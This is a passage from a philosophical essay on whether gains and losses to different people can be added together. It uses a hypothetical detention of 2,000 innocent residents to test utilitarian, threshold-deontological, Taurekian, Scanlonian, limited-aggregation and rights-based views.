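Norcross also argues that people who find his conclusion monstrous already accept something very similar. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many lives in the United States. Higher limits bring only convenience, yet few people think the government has a duty to lower them. Anyone who would support a limit of 50 must also consider whether it should be 40, and then 30, for the same reason.

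Governments make similar choices elsewhere. They build tunnels and bridges knowing that some of the workers may die. Between 1980 and 1999 the oral polio vaccine paralysed about eight Americans a year, including some who had never taken it but had caught the vaccine virus from someone who had. In 2000 the United States switched to an injected vaccine without this risk.

Unlike killing someone to prevent headaches, raising the speed limit causes the deaths of people nobody can identify in advance. Norcross answers by imagining a governor who learns that accidents have killed all but a handful of people in New York. If the governor dropped a hydrogen bomb on the city, nobody would ever know who the survivors had been, but Norcross argues that this would be no better than sending soldiers to kill them by name.

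Norcross does not accept that the victims consented by voting or driving, either. Only about 39 per cent of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, speed limits were not an issue in the campaign, and many of the people who die on the roads are children. Pedestrians, and people who die from the extra pollution, may never have benefited from faster traffic.

These are good answers to anyone who claims that every victim agreed, but a defender of higher speed limits could make a weaker claim. Nearly everyone, including the legislators, travels by road or depends on people who do, and runs some of the risk. Higher limits may therefore be a good bargain for most people before anyone knows who will be killed. The detention resembles this if the police choose people by lot, but not if they pick one neighbourhood.

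Norcross replies to a similar point by supposing that the person who dies to prevent the headaches also had a headache, which someone cures first. The cure hardly makes the killing better. But curing someone's headache just before killing him does not give him a fair share in a bargain. A headache sufferer who knowingly takes a pill with a one-in-ten-billion chance of killing him has accepted a fair bargain, and few people would ban the pill. Speed limits are good evidence that people accept small risks of death in return for small benefits, but weak evidence that they would inflict harm on known individuals, with certainty, for the same benefits.

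### The people left unprotected

If the council refuses to detain anyone, 30 people will die without having consented to it. Each will lose 40 years of life, 80 times what a detainee would lose. Their complaint is easy to overlook because nobody knows who they will be, whereas the detainees can be identified and have families and lawyers.

An opponent can answer that the attackers would kill the 30, whereas the council itself would lock up the 2,000. Many people think inflicting a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. Norcross asks how much worse. On the city's figures, the measure is unjustified if harm inflicted counts even slightly more than 1.2 times as much as harm allowed. If it counts ten times as much, the measure would have to prevent more than 250 deaths, and a large enough attack could cause that many. An opponent who wants to forbid the detention however great the danger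 would have to hold that no amount of harm allowed can outweigh a harm inflicted.

Norcross tests that position with a story about a bomb that will destroy all life on Earth if it detects anyone in Disneyland at noon. Dick, who is absent-minded and hard of hearing, has wandered in. With ten seconds left, Jane can save the world only by shooting him. Norcross thinks she clearly should. Most readers will agree, but the bomb would kill Dick anyway, so he would lose only ten seconds of life. The detainees in the city would be no worse off than anyone else if the council did nothing.

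Neither the detainees nor the 30 consented, but their complaints differ. The detainees' consent matters because they have a claim not to be locked up by the city, which only they can waive. The 30 have a claim to the city's protection, but it may not be a claim to protection by every possible means. European human rights law takes roughly this view. *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998) arose after a teacher obsessed with a pupil shot the boy's father dead. The European Court of Human Rights held that the police must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life, but must respect other people's rights in doing so. Under this ruling, the complaint of the unprotected is a reason to do more policing, but it does not justify detaining people who pose no threat. The judges were interpreting a treaty that already protected liberty,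 so their ruling does not settle the moral question.

### The sheriff and the riot

The Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey tested the argument for the larger total with a harder version of the sheriff's choice between executing an innocent man and allowing a riot. In his version, hundreds of people would die in the riot, and the sheriff would have to frame the man. A utilitarian would normally reply that somebody might discover the truth and that people would then lose their trust in the law, so McCloskey supposed that the sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody will find out. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart discusses the case in his half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism For and Against*.

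Byas, in *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob*, gives three reasons why the execution seems perverse. It uses the man as a mere means to other people's safety, it rewards the rioters for their bloodlust, and it turns the law against murder into a way of committing murder. The city's measure need not involve a mob or a false charge, so a person could condemn the sheriff and still support the council. But the sheriff gains far more relative to what he sacrifices, since he saves hundreds of lives by killing one man, while the council gains 1,200 years by sacrificing 1,000.

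Smart accepted that a consistent utilitarian must tell the sheriff to frame the man. He protested when McCloskey called him "happy" with this conclusion, and he hoped no such case would ever arise. But he pointed out that the alternative is also very hard to accept, since hundreds of people would die painfully to spare one. He admitted that people would rightly dislike and fear a man who could bring himself to do what the theory required, because someone so tough might do terrible things for bad reasons. A utilitarian might therefore prefer to be someone who could not always do what the theory required.

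The reply is consistent, but it offers little support for the council's plan. If it is best for officials to be too squeamish to sacrifice innocent people, it is hard to recommend that they plan such a sacrifice. Smart also demanded very good evidence. He saw no difference in principle between a battalion commander who sacrifices a patrol to save a company and a ruler who causes atrocities to prevent greater ones. He thought tyrants get the facts wrong, because they treat probabilities as certainties and ignore how the atrocities brutalise the people who carry them out. The council's measure does more harm than good if it prevents 24 deaths instead of 30, and few forecasts of terrorism are that precise.

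### Telishment

Many utilitarians would prefer to show that their theory does not require the execution. *Rule utilitarians* try to do this by assessing general rules instead of single acts. Rawls defended a related view of punishment in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), before he rejected utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that a legislator should design the criminal law to benefit society, but a judge should ask only whether the accused broke it.

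Rawls was answering the philosopher E. F. Carritt, who had objected that a utilitarian might hang an innocent man to deter a wave of cruel crimes. Rawls asked who would have the authority to do this, and imagined an institution called "telishment". Under it, senior judges, in consultation with the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of legislators, could arrange the conviction of an innocent man during a crime wave whenever they thought it would benefit society. Officials would have almost unlimited discretion. Nobody could tell whether a convicted man was guilty, or whether to feel sorry for him, and people would wonder whether they might be next. Punishment also works rather like a price system, because it attaches a penalty to breaking the law. If the state also punished people who had not broken it, the penalties would be like prices that change at random, and would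 no longer guide anyone.

Rawls thought it very unlikely that such an institution could benefit society, and in the city's case a little fear may be enough to make the detention harmful too. The surplus of 200 years comes to about an hour and three-quarters for each resident. If the average resident loses more than that to worry, knowing that the police may lock up innocent people, the measure does more harm than good.

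### Secret measures and known groups

This protection depends on people knowing about the practice. Rawls required that an institution's powers be "publicly ascertainable", which excludes a wholly secret one. But a utilitarian needs a reason to accept that requirement. McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, argued that rule utilitarians are no better placed than other utilitarians to avoid unjust punishments. Binder and Smith, in *Framed*, find a better answer in Bentham, who treated utility as a standard for public decisions. If officials deceive the public, nobody else can check whether they are promoting the public good. This is a strong reason to forbid secret sacrifices in general. But a sacrifice that stays secret alarms nobody, so this reason does not show that every secret sacrifice lowers the total.

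Officials often fail to keep such secrets, and the damage can be large. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service watched about 400 black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them or telling them what they had. The economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker later estimated that news of the study reduced older black men's use of health care and cut their life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half. Their estimate supports Rawls's warning about lost trust. But mainly black men lost that trust, and most white Americans had no reason to think that doctors would treat them the same way.

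A public practice can also leave most people calm if they know it will never apply to them. If everyone in the city feels at risk, an average loss of an hour and three-quarters cancels the surplus. If only the residents of one neighbourhood of 2,000 do, each of them has to lose the equivalent of about five more weeks, on top of the half-year in detention. Narveson (2008), in *When, If Ever, Do We Aggregate?*, accepts minimising total harm as a sensible policy when people are randomly placed among those it may affect, but adds that they often are not. Governments take advantage of this. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* (2023), a law review article, gives mass arrests, sobriety checkpoints and profiling as examples of policies that knowingly burden innocent people. Voters have some reason to care how the police run a checkpoint, because it stops every driver, but most have no such reason to care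 about profiling.

Rawls's division of labour between judges and legislators does not help the minority much either. Byas imagines a country in which vigilantes will brutally attack blasphemers unless the legislature makes blasphemy a crime, punishable mostly by fines. A legislature that looks only at consequences will pass the law, and judges who convict only the guilty will then enforce it. Pakistan's parliament did something similar in 1974, when it amended the constitution to declare members of the Ahmadi sect non-Muslims after months of riots against them. Conceding to the rioters did not bring the Ahmadis lasting safety. A decree in 1984 made it a crime for them to call themselves Muslims, and in 2010 gunmen killed more than 80 people at two Ahmadi places of worship in Lahore. The city's council is also a legislature, so a rule that binds only judges would not stop the council from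 authorising the detention.

### Thresholds and supreme emergency

*Threshold deontology* limits the argument from the larger total more directly, by holding that only a catastrophe can override a constraint. Bernard Williams, who wrote the other half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, noted that one can reject consequentialism without believing that any type of act is wrong whatever the consequences. He suggested it might be "a mark of sense" to think that a sufficiently awful outcome could always justify an exception.

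The best-known version comes from the American political theorist Michael Walzer. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he argued that a government may deliberately kill innocent people only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is imminent and far worse than an ordinary defeat. His example was Britain's bombing of German cities. He thought it might have been defensible while Britain had no other way to fight back and a Nazi victory seemed close, but not after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and the danger had receded. Walzer held that even a justified sacrifice remained a wrong, and that leaders who ordered it should bear the guilt.

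A follower of Walzer would reject the council's measure, but it is much harder to say where the threshold lies. If it lay at 1,000 deaths, the council would have to let 999 people die, but with one more person in danger, 2,000 others would lose their protection. The American legal theorist Larry Alexander has criticised such lines as arbitrary. Defenders can reply that many useful distinctions have no sharp boundary, and that 30 deaths can fall clearly below the threshold and 300,000 clearly above it even if nobody can settle the cases in between.

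A greater difficulty arises once the threshold is passed. If ordinary summing takes over, a council may detain 79 more people for six months each to save one more life. The right then gives no protection in an emergency, when people are most likely to need it. Requiring a fixed ratio at every scale, such as ten years saved for each year of detention, would avoid this sudden loss of protection. But detention would then be permitted whenever the ratio was met, so the view would become a way of summing that gives extra weight to the harm the council inflicts.

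A threshold view also needs a rule about which benefits count. In *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, Norcross (2008) describes a limit that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed. Thomson allowed that enough good could justify infringing some rights, but not if it consisted of tiny gains to many people. Under this limit, the council could appeal to the 40 years that each survivor gains, but not to an hour's calm for each of the other 998,000 residents.

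The people who decide that an emergency has begun are usually the people who want the extra power. Officials will be blamed for an attack if they do too little, and the burden of doing too much may fall only on a few people without influence. After September 11, Britain was the only European country to declare an emergency that suspended part of its obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights. Lord Hoffmann, the most sceptical of the judges in the Belmarsh case, accepted that terrorists could kill many people but denied that they threatened the life of the nation.

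Governments are also slow to admit that an emergency has ended. On Walzer's account, Britain's emergency was over by 1942, yet most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that. Constitutions can make it harder to prolong an emergency. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and requires a 60 per cent vote for every extension after the first. That may restrain a government whose policy frightens a large part of the country. It would do little for the 2,000 detainees, who are 0.2 per cent of the city and would need more than 40 per cent of the city's representatives to block an extension.

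## Whether gains to different people can be added together

Even if a council detains people only in a catastrophe and counts only large benefits, it is still adding up gains and losses that fall on different people. Rawls and Nozick both objected to this by appealing to the *separateness of persons*. They argued that each person has only one life, and that a gain in somebody else's life does not make up for a loss in one's own.

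In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick observed that people go to the dentist and accept some pain now to avoid worse pain later. This makes sense because the same person suffers and benefits. He denied that a society can make the same kind of trade-off, because there is no larger being that both suffers when the state sacrifices a citizen and benefits when others gain. There are only different people, and the one the state sacrifices gets nothing in return. Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that "utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." He thought utilitarians went wrong by extending one person's prudence to a whole society, as if everybody's desires belonged to a single individual.

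A resident of the city might well accept six months in a cell in exchange for about seven more months of life. The council's measure has the same ratio of gain to loss, but the detainees lose the six months and other people gain the seven.

Rawls used the point to argue about how a society should share out benefits and burdens, while Nozick used it to argue for limits on what anyone may do to a person without that person's consent. One can accept either conclusion and reject the other.

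### What follows from separateness

Norcross divides the charge in a similar way in *Two Dogmas of Deontology*. It may be a claim about value, that gains and losses to different people do not add up to a better or worse outcome. Or it may be a claim about duty, that even if they do add up, the larger total does not determine what anyone ought to do.

Two cases from the British philosopher Philippa Foot illustrate the difference. In one, a rescuer can save either five people drowning in one place or one person drowning in another. In the other, the rescuer can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. In both cases, one person dies if the rescuer saves the five. Anyone who thinks the rescuer should save the five in the first case but must not drive over the person in the second is therefore making a claim about duty, since the number of deaths is the same.

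Norcross considers the claim about value untenable. He argues that the claim about duty depends on distinctions, such as the one between killing and letting die, whose moral importance almost all consequentialists deny. He concludes that the separateness of persons poses no special threat to consequentialism. This may be true if a threat has to start from premises that consequentialists accept. But someone who already believes that running a person over is worse than failing to reach five others has no reason to give up that belief just because consequentialists don't share it.

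Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, considers several things that critics might mean by separateness and argues that none of them is a good reason to reject aggregation. Critics may mean, for instance, that utilitarians ignore how welfare is distributed. But one can add up welfare and care about its distribution as well. Hirose gives a formula for two people whose levels of welfare are w₁ and w₂:

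goodness = ½(w₁ + w₂) − ¼|w₁ − w₂|

Suppose an outcome for two people is scored by taking their average welfare and subtracting a quarter of the gap between them. If both have 10, the outcome scores 10. If one has 16 and the other has 6, the average rises to 11, but subtracting 2.5 for the gap lowers the score to 8.5. The equal outcome therefore ranks higher, although its total welfare is smaller.

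Brink (1993) similarly argues in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory* that a utilitarian who gives priority to the worse-off can respect the separateness of persons. That priority would favour the council in the city, because the people who would die without the measure are the worst off.

In a later essay, *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation* (2020), Brink says that separateness raises the question of how far to aggregate but does not answer it. This seems right. Nobody will compensate the 2,000 for their half a year if the council acts, or the 30 for their lives if it does nothing. The separateness of persons applies equally to both groups, so it cannot by itself show which group should bear the loss.

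### Taurek's coin

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the American philosopher John Taurek argued that the number of people a rescuer can save does not matter in itself. He imagined someone with a limited supply of a life-saving drug. *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (Lawlor, 2006) explains that one man, David, needs all of it to survive, while five other people need only a fifth each. Taurek saw no reason to save the five merely because there are more of them. Each of the six could lose a life, but nobody would lose five lives. Taurek was inclined to toss a coin, which would give all six an equal chance.

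Taurek argued that David would be permitted to take the drug if he owned it, and inferred that a stranger who owned it would be permitted to give it to him. Parfit (1978) replied in *Innumerate Ethics* that this permission may belong only to David, because the life he would be saving is his own. Without this restriction, Taurek's reasoning would also allow a rescuer to save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life. Similarly, a resident of the city might be entitled to hide from the police even if the council was right to send them, so the fact that the detainees are permitted to resist does not show that the council should give up.

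Taurek also said he could not understand how anyone could add up the pains of different people. Parfit compared this with a passage by C. S. Lewis, who wrote that if two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity x, one may say that the room contains 2x of pain, but nobody in it is suffering 2x. Parfit answered that people who add up pains do not think anyone feels the total. He argued that fifty headaches over one person's lifetime involve more suffering than one headache, although the person never has all fifty at once, and that the same is therefore true of fifty headaches had by different people.

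Taurek thought that saving the larger number showed unequal concern for each person. Parfit thought it followed from equal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He agreed that there is something to be said for tossing a coin to give David a chance, but the same is true of tossing a coin between saving one stranger's life and saving another's arm. He thought that in both cases too much would be lost if the toss went the wrong way.

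One can also defend saving the five without adding gains together, by combining two principles that Hirose discusses. The first, impartiality, is that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in which people occupy which positions. The second, the Pareto principle, is that an outcome is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Saving just one of the five would be as good as saving David, by impartiality. Saving all five is better than saving just that one, by the Pareto principle, because it is better for the other four and worse for nobody. So saving all five is better than saving David. Some of Taurek's defenders reject the combination of these principles, apparently because they think it already overlooks the separateness of persons. They must then give up one of the two principles, both of which are more modest than utilitarianism, or deny that the conclusion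 follows from the two rankings.

Taurek's view would do little to help the city's detainees anyway. If numbers do not count, the council has no more reason to prevent 30 deaths than to prevent one, but the detainees also cannot object that there are 2,000 of them. *Counting Years of Life* (2026) suggests softening Taurek's view by taking life expectancy into account. That would help the detainees even less, because each person in danger of dying stands to lose 40 years of life.

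Parfit's essay also contains a suggestion that is more useful to opponents of aggregation. Some people believe that we should save one person from agony before we save any number of others from minor pain. Parfit pointed out that they can explain this belief without Taurek's view, because the urgency of a moral claim may not correspond to how bad the outcome is. They can agree that it is worse for a million people to be in pain than for one, and that a rescuer should help the million before one person who faces an equal harm, but still think that one person's much greater need comes first.

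### Jones and the World Cup

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a well-known case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is working in the transmitter room of a television station when equipment falls on him. It crushes his hand and keeps giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to stop broadcasting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match has another hour to run, and a great many people are watching. Jones's injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thought the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

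If viewers' disappointments add up, enough of them must outweigh Jones's pain. Scanlon avoided this result by *pairwise comparison*, which weighs one person's complaint against one other person's at a time. Jones can object to an hour of agony, and no viewer's complaint about missing fifteen minutes of football is nearly as strong. On Scanlon's theory, the viewers cannot pool their complaints, because a principle has to be justifiable to each person individually.

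Scanlon did not think this committed him to tossing a coin between David and the five. One of the five has a complaint as strong as David's, so those two balance. If the rescuer then tossed a coin, the other four could object that their presence had made no difference. The number of people can therefore break a tie between equally serious complaints. Critics such as Michael Otsuka answered that this argument covertly compares groups, since no single one of the four has a stronger complaint than David. According to Hirose, Parfit later urged Scanlon to drop his theory's restriction to individual complaints because it limits the theory's scope.

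The restriction also produces some very harsh results. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, asks whether one should save one person from death or a million people from quadriplegia. Death is the greater loss for any one person, so strict pairwise comparison favours saving the single person, however many others will become quadriplegic. Scanlon himself was willing to give numbers some weight in cases like this. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* notes that writers who avoid aggregation elsewhere admit that they may need some of it here.

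### Limited aggregation

*Limited aggregation* is an attempt to preserve our judgments about both Jones and the million. On this view, claims may be summed against a serious claim only if each is serious enough. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a version he calls "Aggregate Relevant Claims". Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, describes the rule roughly as follows.

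1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help.
2. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest claim competing with it.
4. One should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, giving more weight to stronger ones.

Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, gives paraplegia and the loss of a finger as examples. Paraplegia is close enough to death in severity to be relevant, so a doctor may treat many people facing paraplegia instead of one who is dying. The loss of a finger is too minor, so no number of lost fingers can outweigh a life.

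Supporters explain relevance in several ways. The American philosopher Frances Kamm thinks it would be disrespectful to a dying person even to consider the loss of someone else's finger. Voorhoeve's 2014 explanation is based on when people are permitted to put themselves first. A person is not permitted to save their own finger rather than a stranger's life, so the loss of a finger is irrelevant to a death. But they are permitted to save the use of their legs instead, so paraplegia is relevant. Taurek inferred from David's permission to save himself that anyone may save David, whereas Voorhoeve uses such permissions only to decide which claims to count.

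Voorhoeve's test has no sharp boundary, and people will disagree over how much someone may keep for themselves when a stranger's life is at stake. But the boundary depends on a question people can answer about their own conduct, rather than on a bare assertion that headaches are too small to count.

### Horton's objection

The philosopher Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation gives inconsistent verdicts when choices are combined. Hart restates the argument using an example about hospital wards. Suppose four lost limbs are exactly as serious as one death, and four lost fingers exactly as serious as one case of paraplegia. Lost fingers can be weighed against paraplegia but not against death.

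| | One option | The other option | Better to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Ward A: 1 death | Ward B: 5 lost limbs | Ward B |
| Second choice | Ward C: 100 cases of paraplegia | Ward D: 1,000 lost fingers | Ward D |
| Wards merged | A and C together | B and D together | A and C |

When the hospital compares ward A with B and ward C with D, wards B and D win. But if it merges the pairs, it must either save wards A and C, preventing one death and 100 cases of paraplegia, or save wards B and D, preventing five lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers. Hart thinks limited aggregationists must then save A and C, even though each lost its separate comparison. He also shows that they cannot avoid results of this kind. If the hospital had instead compared A with D and C with B, wards A and C would have won both times.

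Hart denies that this is fatal. He thinks claims affect one another, as football players do. A team can lose even if each of its players is better than the opponent in the same position. The 1,000 lost fingers count against paraplegia, but they no longer count once the hospital must weigh them against a death that nothing else has outweighed. Hart therefore proposes matching each claim with the relevant competing claim closest to it in strength. In the merged wards, the lost limbs are matched with the cases of paraplegia, which leaves nothing to outweigh the death.

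The answer works less well when one person is free to make both choices separately. Horton imagines someone with a pair of buttons on each side, one pair for wards A and B and the other for C and D. If the person's arms are slightly too short to reach both pairs at once, they should press B and then D. If their arms were longer, it would be permissible to press A and C together. Hart replies that arm length makes no difference, because choices should be judged together only if making one affects the other, and these are independent. But then a person who can choose freely should end up with a combination of rescues that they ought to refuse if it were offered as a package.

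Wu makes this drawback even clearer with an example of a rescuer who has to make three choices on three days. In it, 20 arms are worth saving instead of a life, and 20 fingers instead of an arm, but no number of fingers is worth saving instead of a life.

| Day | One option | The other option | Better to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
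| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | 1 life |

A rescuer who makes the better choice each day saves 1 life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, but would have saved twice as many of each by making the opposite choice each day.

Wu defends limited aggregation by distinguishing two ways to make a series of choices. A rescuer can consider only the people affected by the present choice, or can compare whole series and carry out the best one. Horton finds it absurd that a rescuer who considers only the present choice can reach a result they would have been forbidden to choose all at once on Monday. He also finds it absurd that a rescuer who plans ahead might have to act differently on Monday because their weak heart could kill them before Tuesday. Wu answers that each objection assumes the way of choosing that the other attacks. A supporter of limited aggregation has to pick one way of choosing, but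 does not have to satisfy both.

Wu adds that the same conflict arises in cases that don't involve aggregation across people. In one example, a machine gives electric shocks on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each step up is barely noticeable and earns the person attached to it $10,000. Every step seems worth taking, but someone who takes them all ends up in excruciating pain with $10 million, and may reasonably wish they had never started. The example is controversial because some philosophers think one of the steps must be a mistake.

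It seems better for a government to plan ahead. A city council knows that it will make many decisions about the same residents, and a council that saved half as many people as it could have, in every category, would have governed badly. But planning also has a disadvantage for minorities, because whether a group may be made to bear a burden could then depend on unrelated measures in the council's programme. Utilitarians don't have this problem, because their totals are the same whether they add them up daily or all at once. This is an advantage of their view, though it doesn't show that enough disappointed viewers could justify leaving Jones in pain.

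Risk is a further problem for limited aggregation. If enough people cure headaches in a way that carries a tiny risk of death, somebody will probably die. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, observes that refusing to trade a life for any number of headaches seems to fit common sense when people have perfect information, but that in the real world they never have it. The council does not know that its measure will prevent 30 deaths. To apply limited aggregation, it would have to decide how probable a death must be to count as a serious claim.

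### The city with two different gains

Comparing two forms of the city's gain shows how these views differ. In the first, the measure saves no lives but gives each of a million residents relief from worry worth 10.5 hours of life. Every resident actually receives this benefit, whereas the 10.5 hours in the original example was only an average. The second is the original measure, which saves 30 lives. The total gain is about 1,200 years in both cases, and the detention is the same.

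| | 10.5 hours for each of a million | 40 years for each of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Summing everything | Allowed: 1,200 years against 1,000 | Allowed: 1,200 years against 1,000 |
| Pairwise comparison | Forbidden: 10.5 hours against half a year | Allowed: 40 years against half a year |
| Limited aggregation | Forbidden: the hours are irrelevant | Allowed |

In the version where the detention only relieves worry, no resident could reasonably prefer 10.5 hours of calm to sparing somebody else six months in a cell, so the calm is irrelevant on Voorhoeve's test. The council could not justify the detention even if it calmed a hundred million people. The test therefore protects against the kind of measure that troubled Waldron, in which a government jails people to soothe an exaggerated fear.

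This protection is easily lost, however. If calmer residents also drive more safely, and this saves one of them from a fatal accident, that resident has a complaint against doing nothing, which would have meant losing 40 years of life. Under strict pairwise comparison, that one complaint reverses the verdict. A government that wants to detain a minority therefore has a reason to describe a vague benefit to everyone as a few lives saved, and in a large population it can often find some lives that the policy would save.

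In the version with 30 lives, pairwise comparison supports the council, at least if complaints are judged ex post rather than by each resident's prospects. Limited aggregation leads to the same result, but the reason depends on whether six months' detention is relevant to a death. One test of this is whether a person may refuse to spend six months in a cell to save a stranger's life. Many people would say that accepting would be generous but not a duty. If they are right, detention is relevant, and the council has to compare sums much as a utilitarian would. Otherwise, the detainees' claims count for nothing beside a life, and the council may detain them all.

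This can leave a minority worse off than utilitarianism would. If the measure would prevent only one death, a utilitarian would reject it. Under strict pairwise comparison, one person's 40 years still outweigh each detainee's half a year, and the number of detainees makes no difference because their losses can't be added together any more than the majority's small gains can. The council could therefore detain 2,000 people, or even 20,000, to save one.

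*Outline of a taxonomy of approaches to aggregation*, an essay on convicting the innocent, finds a related weakness in views that require individual benefits and burdens to be of similar weight. It starts from a maxim in James Joyce's *Ulysses*, that it is better for 99 guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to be wrongly condemned. Such a view would forbid jailing an innocent person to secure the conviction of 99 people for being drunk and disorderly. But if the 99 had committed terrible crimes, it would permit a correspondingly terrible punishment of the innocent person. The essay calls this a serious flaw and favors an upper limit on what anyone may have to bear for the benefit of others. Such a limit would protect the innocent person by restricting how the state may treat people, rather than which benefits it may add together.

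Suppose a surgeon can save five dying patients only by killing a healthy one. All six have equally strong complaints, since each stands to lose a life, and if numbers break ties, the surgeon should save the five. If killing the healthy patient is still wrong, the reason cannot be that the benefits being added together are too small. Limits on adding gains together can protect a minority from being sacrificed for small gains to many people, but not from being sacrificed to save lives, which is what governments usually claim their security measures do. The objection from consent therefore needs a separate basis, in a right that the detainees can refuse to give up even when someone else has far more to lose.

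## Rights, and the consent needed to set them aside

People can usually waive their rights, as boxers waive the right not to be punched, and a waiver also changes what third parties may do. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, points out that a spectator may not attack one boxer to defend the other, because neither is wronging the other. But waivers have limits. When Evander Holyfield fought Mike Tyson in 1997, he had agreed to be punched, but not to have part of his ear bitten off.

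### Volunteers and conscripts

Suppose a company of soldiers can escape an ambush only if one of them draws the enemy's fire. In one version, a soldier hears the odds and offers to go. In another, the commander picks a soldier and threatens to shoot him if he refuses. The danger and the number of lives saved are the same, so adding up gains and losses gives the same total in both versions. But only the soldier who was forced to go would, if he died, have a complaint that his comrades sacrificed him.

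Consent sets aside a right only under certain conditions. The American judges who convicted Nazi doctors at Nuremberg in 1947 listed most of these conditions in what became the Nuremberg Code. Under the Code, anyone who takes part in an experiment must be competent to decide, know enough about the risks, and choose without force, fraud or duress. A subject who cannot bear to continue must also be free to stop.

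Real agreements often meet these conditions only in part. In 1900 a US Army team in Cuba offered Spanish immigrants $100 in gold to expose themselves to yellow fever, and another $100 if they caught it. The team used written contracts, which was unusual then, but wrote in them that the men could not avoid infection on the island anyway. Oleksiy Ananenko was one of three men who waded beneath the wrecked Chernobyl reactor in 1986 to open drainage valves. He is often called a volunteer, but he later said that it was his job and that his employers could have sacked him for refusing. He therefore had less choice than someone who answers a call for volunteers, though more than a soldier who would be shot for refusing.

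People can usually withdraw their consent, too. In 1978 David Shimp took a test to see whether his bone marrow might save his cousin, Robert McFall, who had a fatal blood disease. The marrow matched, but Shimp refused to go further. A Pennsylvania judge called the refusal morally indefensible but would not order him to donate, and McFall died soon afterwards. Enlisted soldiers are an exception, since they give up the right to leave until their fixed term ends.

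The city council could not answer the objection by asking for volunteers. If detention prevents deaths because the attacker is among the people detained, it works only by holding someone who would not volunteer. The council could still ask his innocent neighbours to accept detention, but any of them could refuse.

Respecting consent also means letting people make sacrifices. Parry imagines that Benny joins an unpaid medical experiment that will shorten his life by a year but help to cure a disease he does not have. Sally locks him in his house for his own good. Parry thinks this is clearly wrong, even though it leaves Benny better off.

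### Which harms people have a right against

The premise that each of the 2,000 has a right against this kind of detention should not depend on a right against every harm, because there is no such right. A baker who opens a better shop may ruin the one across the street, and someone who breaks off an engagement may cause more misery than a burglar does, but neither needs anyone's consent to do so.

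Nozick started from the claim that individuals have rights, but admitted that his book gave no precise theory of their moral basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* adds that he moved from the separateness of persons to the claim that imposing a sacrifice on someone wrongs that person, without recognising that this was a further step. That step requires the idea that people have ends of their own to pursue, and that we fail to respect this when we sacrifice people for our own ends.

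Detention fits this idea unusually well, because someone in a cell can pursue hardly any ends. A right not to be locked up without fault is therefore easier to defend than Nozick's general theory, which he also used to condemn most taxation.

The premise that only consent or liability removes the right is more doubtful, at least if it means that nothing else can justify acting against it. Philosophers often distinguish infringing a right from violating it. Vallentyne explains in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* that someone infringes a right by crossing the boundary it protects without suitable authorisation, and violates it if there is also no conclusive justification. Lightly striking one person to save millions would infringe that person's right without violating it.

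The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a more realistic example of a backpacker who breaks into a stranger's cabin to save his own life. The owner has not consented and has done nothing wrong. Chapman, introducing a volume on compensatory justice, describes the break-in as a justified invasion of the owner's rights for which the owner is owed compensation. Even Nozick left open the possibility of infringing rights to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

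These cases are evidence against an absolute ban, but they give the council little support. The backpacker saves a life by breaking a window and taking some food, and he can pay for both. The council would take half a year from each of 2,000 people, which it could not give back, for a total gain only 1.2 times the loss.

### Trolleys and footbridges

How a harm comes about may also affect whether a right forbids it. In a case that Philippa Foot introduced and others adapted, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In a variant by Judith Jarvis Thomson, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Either act kills one person and saves five, but in a 2020 survey of philosophers, 63 per cent favoured turning the trolley and 22 per cent favoured pushing the man.

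The usual explanation is that pushing the man uses him as a means, because his body stops the trolley and the plan fails without him. The person on the side track contributes nothing to saving the five, and the bystander would prefer the track to be empty. On this view, the right not to be used as a means is stricter than the right not to be harmed as a side effect.

The innocent people in the chosen neighbourhood resemble the person on the side track, and the council might argue that if a bystander may turn the trolley, the council may detain them. But turning the trolley saves five people and kills one. Parry suggests that a ratio of about that size may be necessary to justify killing an innocent person even as a side effect, and that saving only one life is certainly not enough. If the council likewise had to save five years of life for each year of detention, it would have to prevent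 125 deaths.

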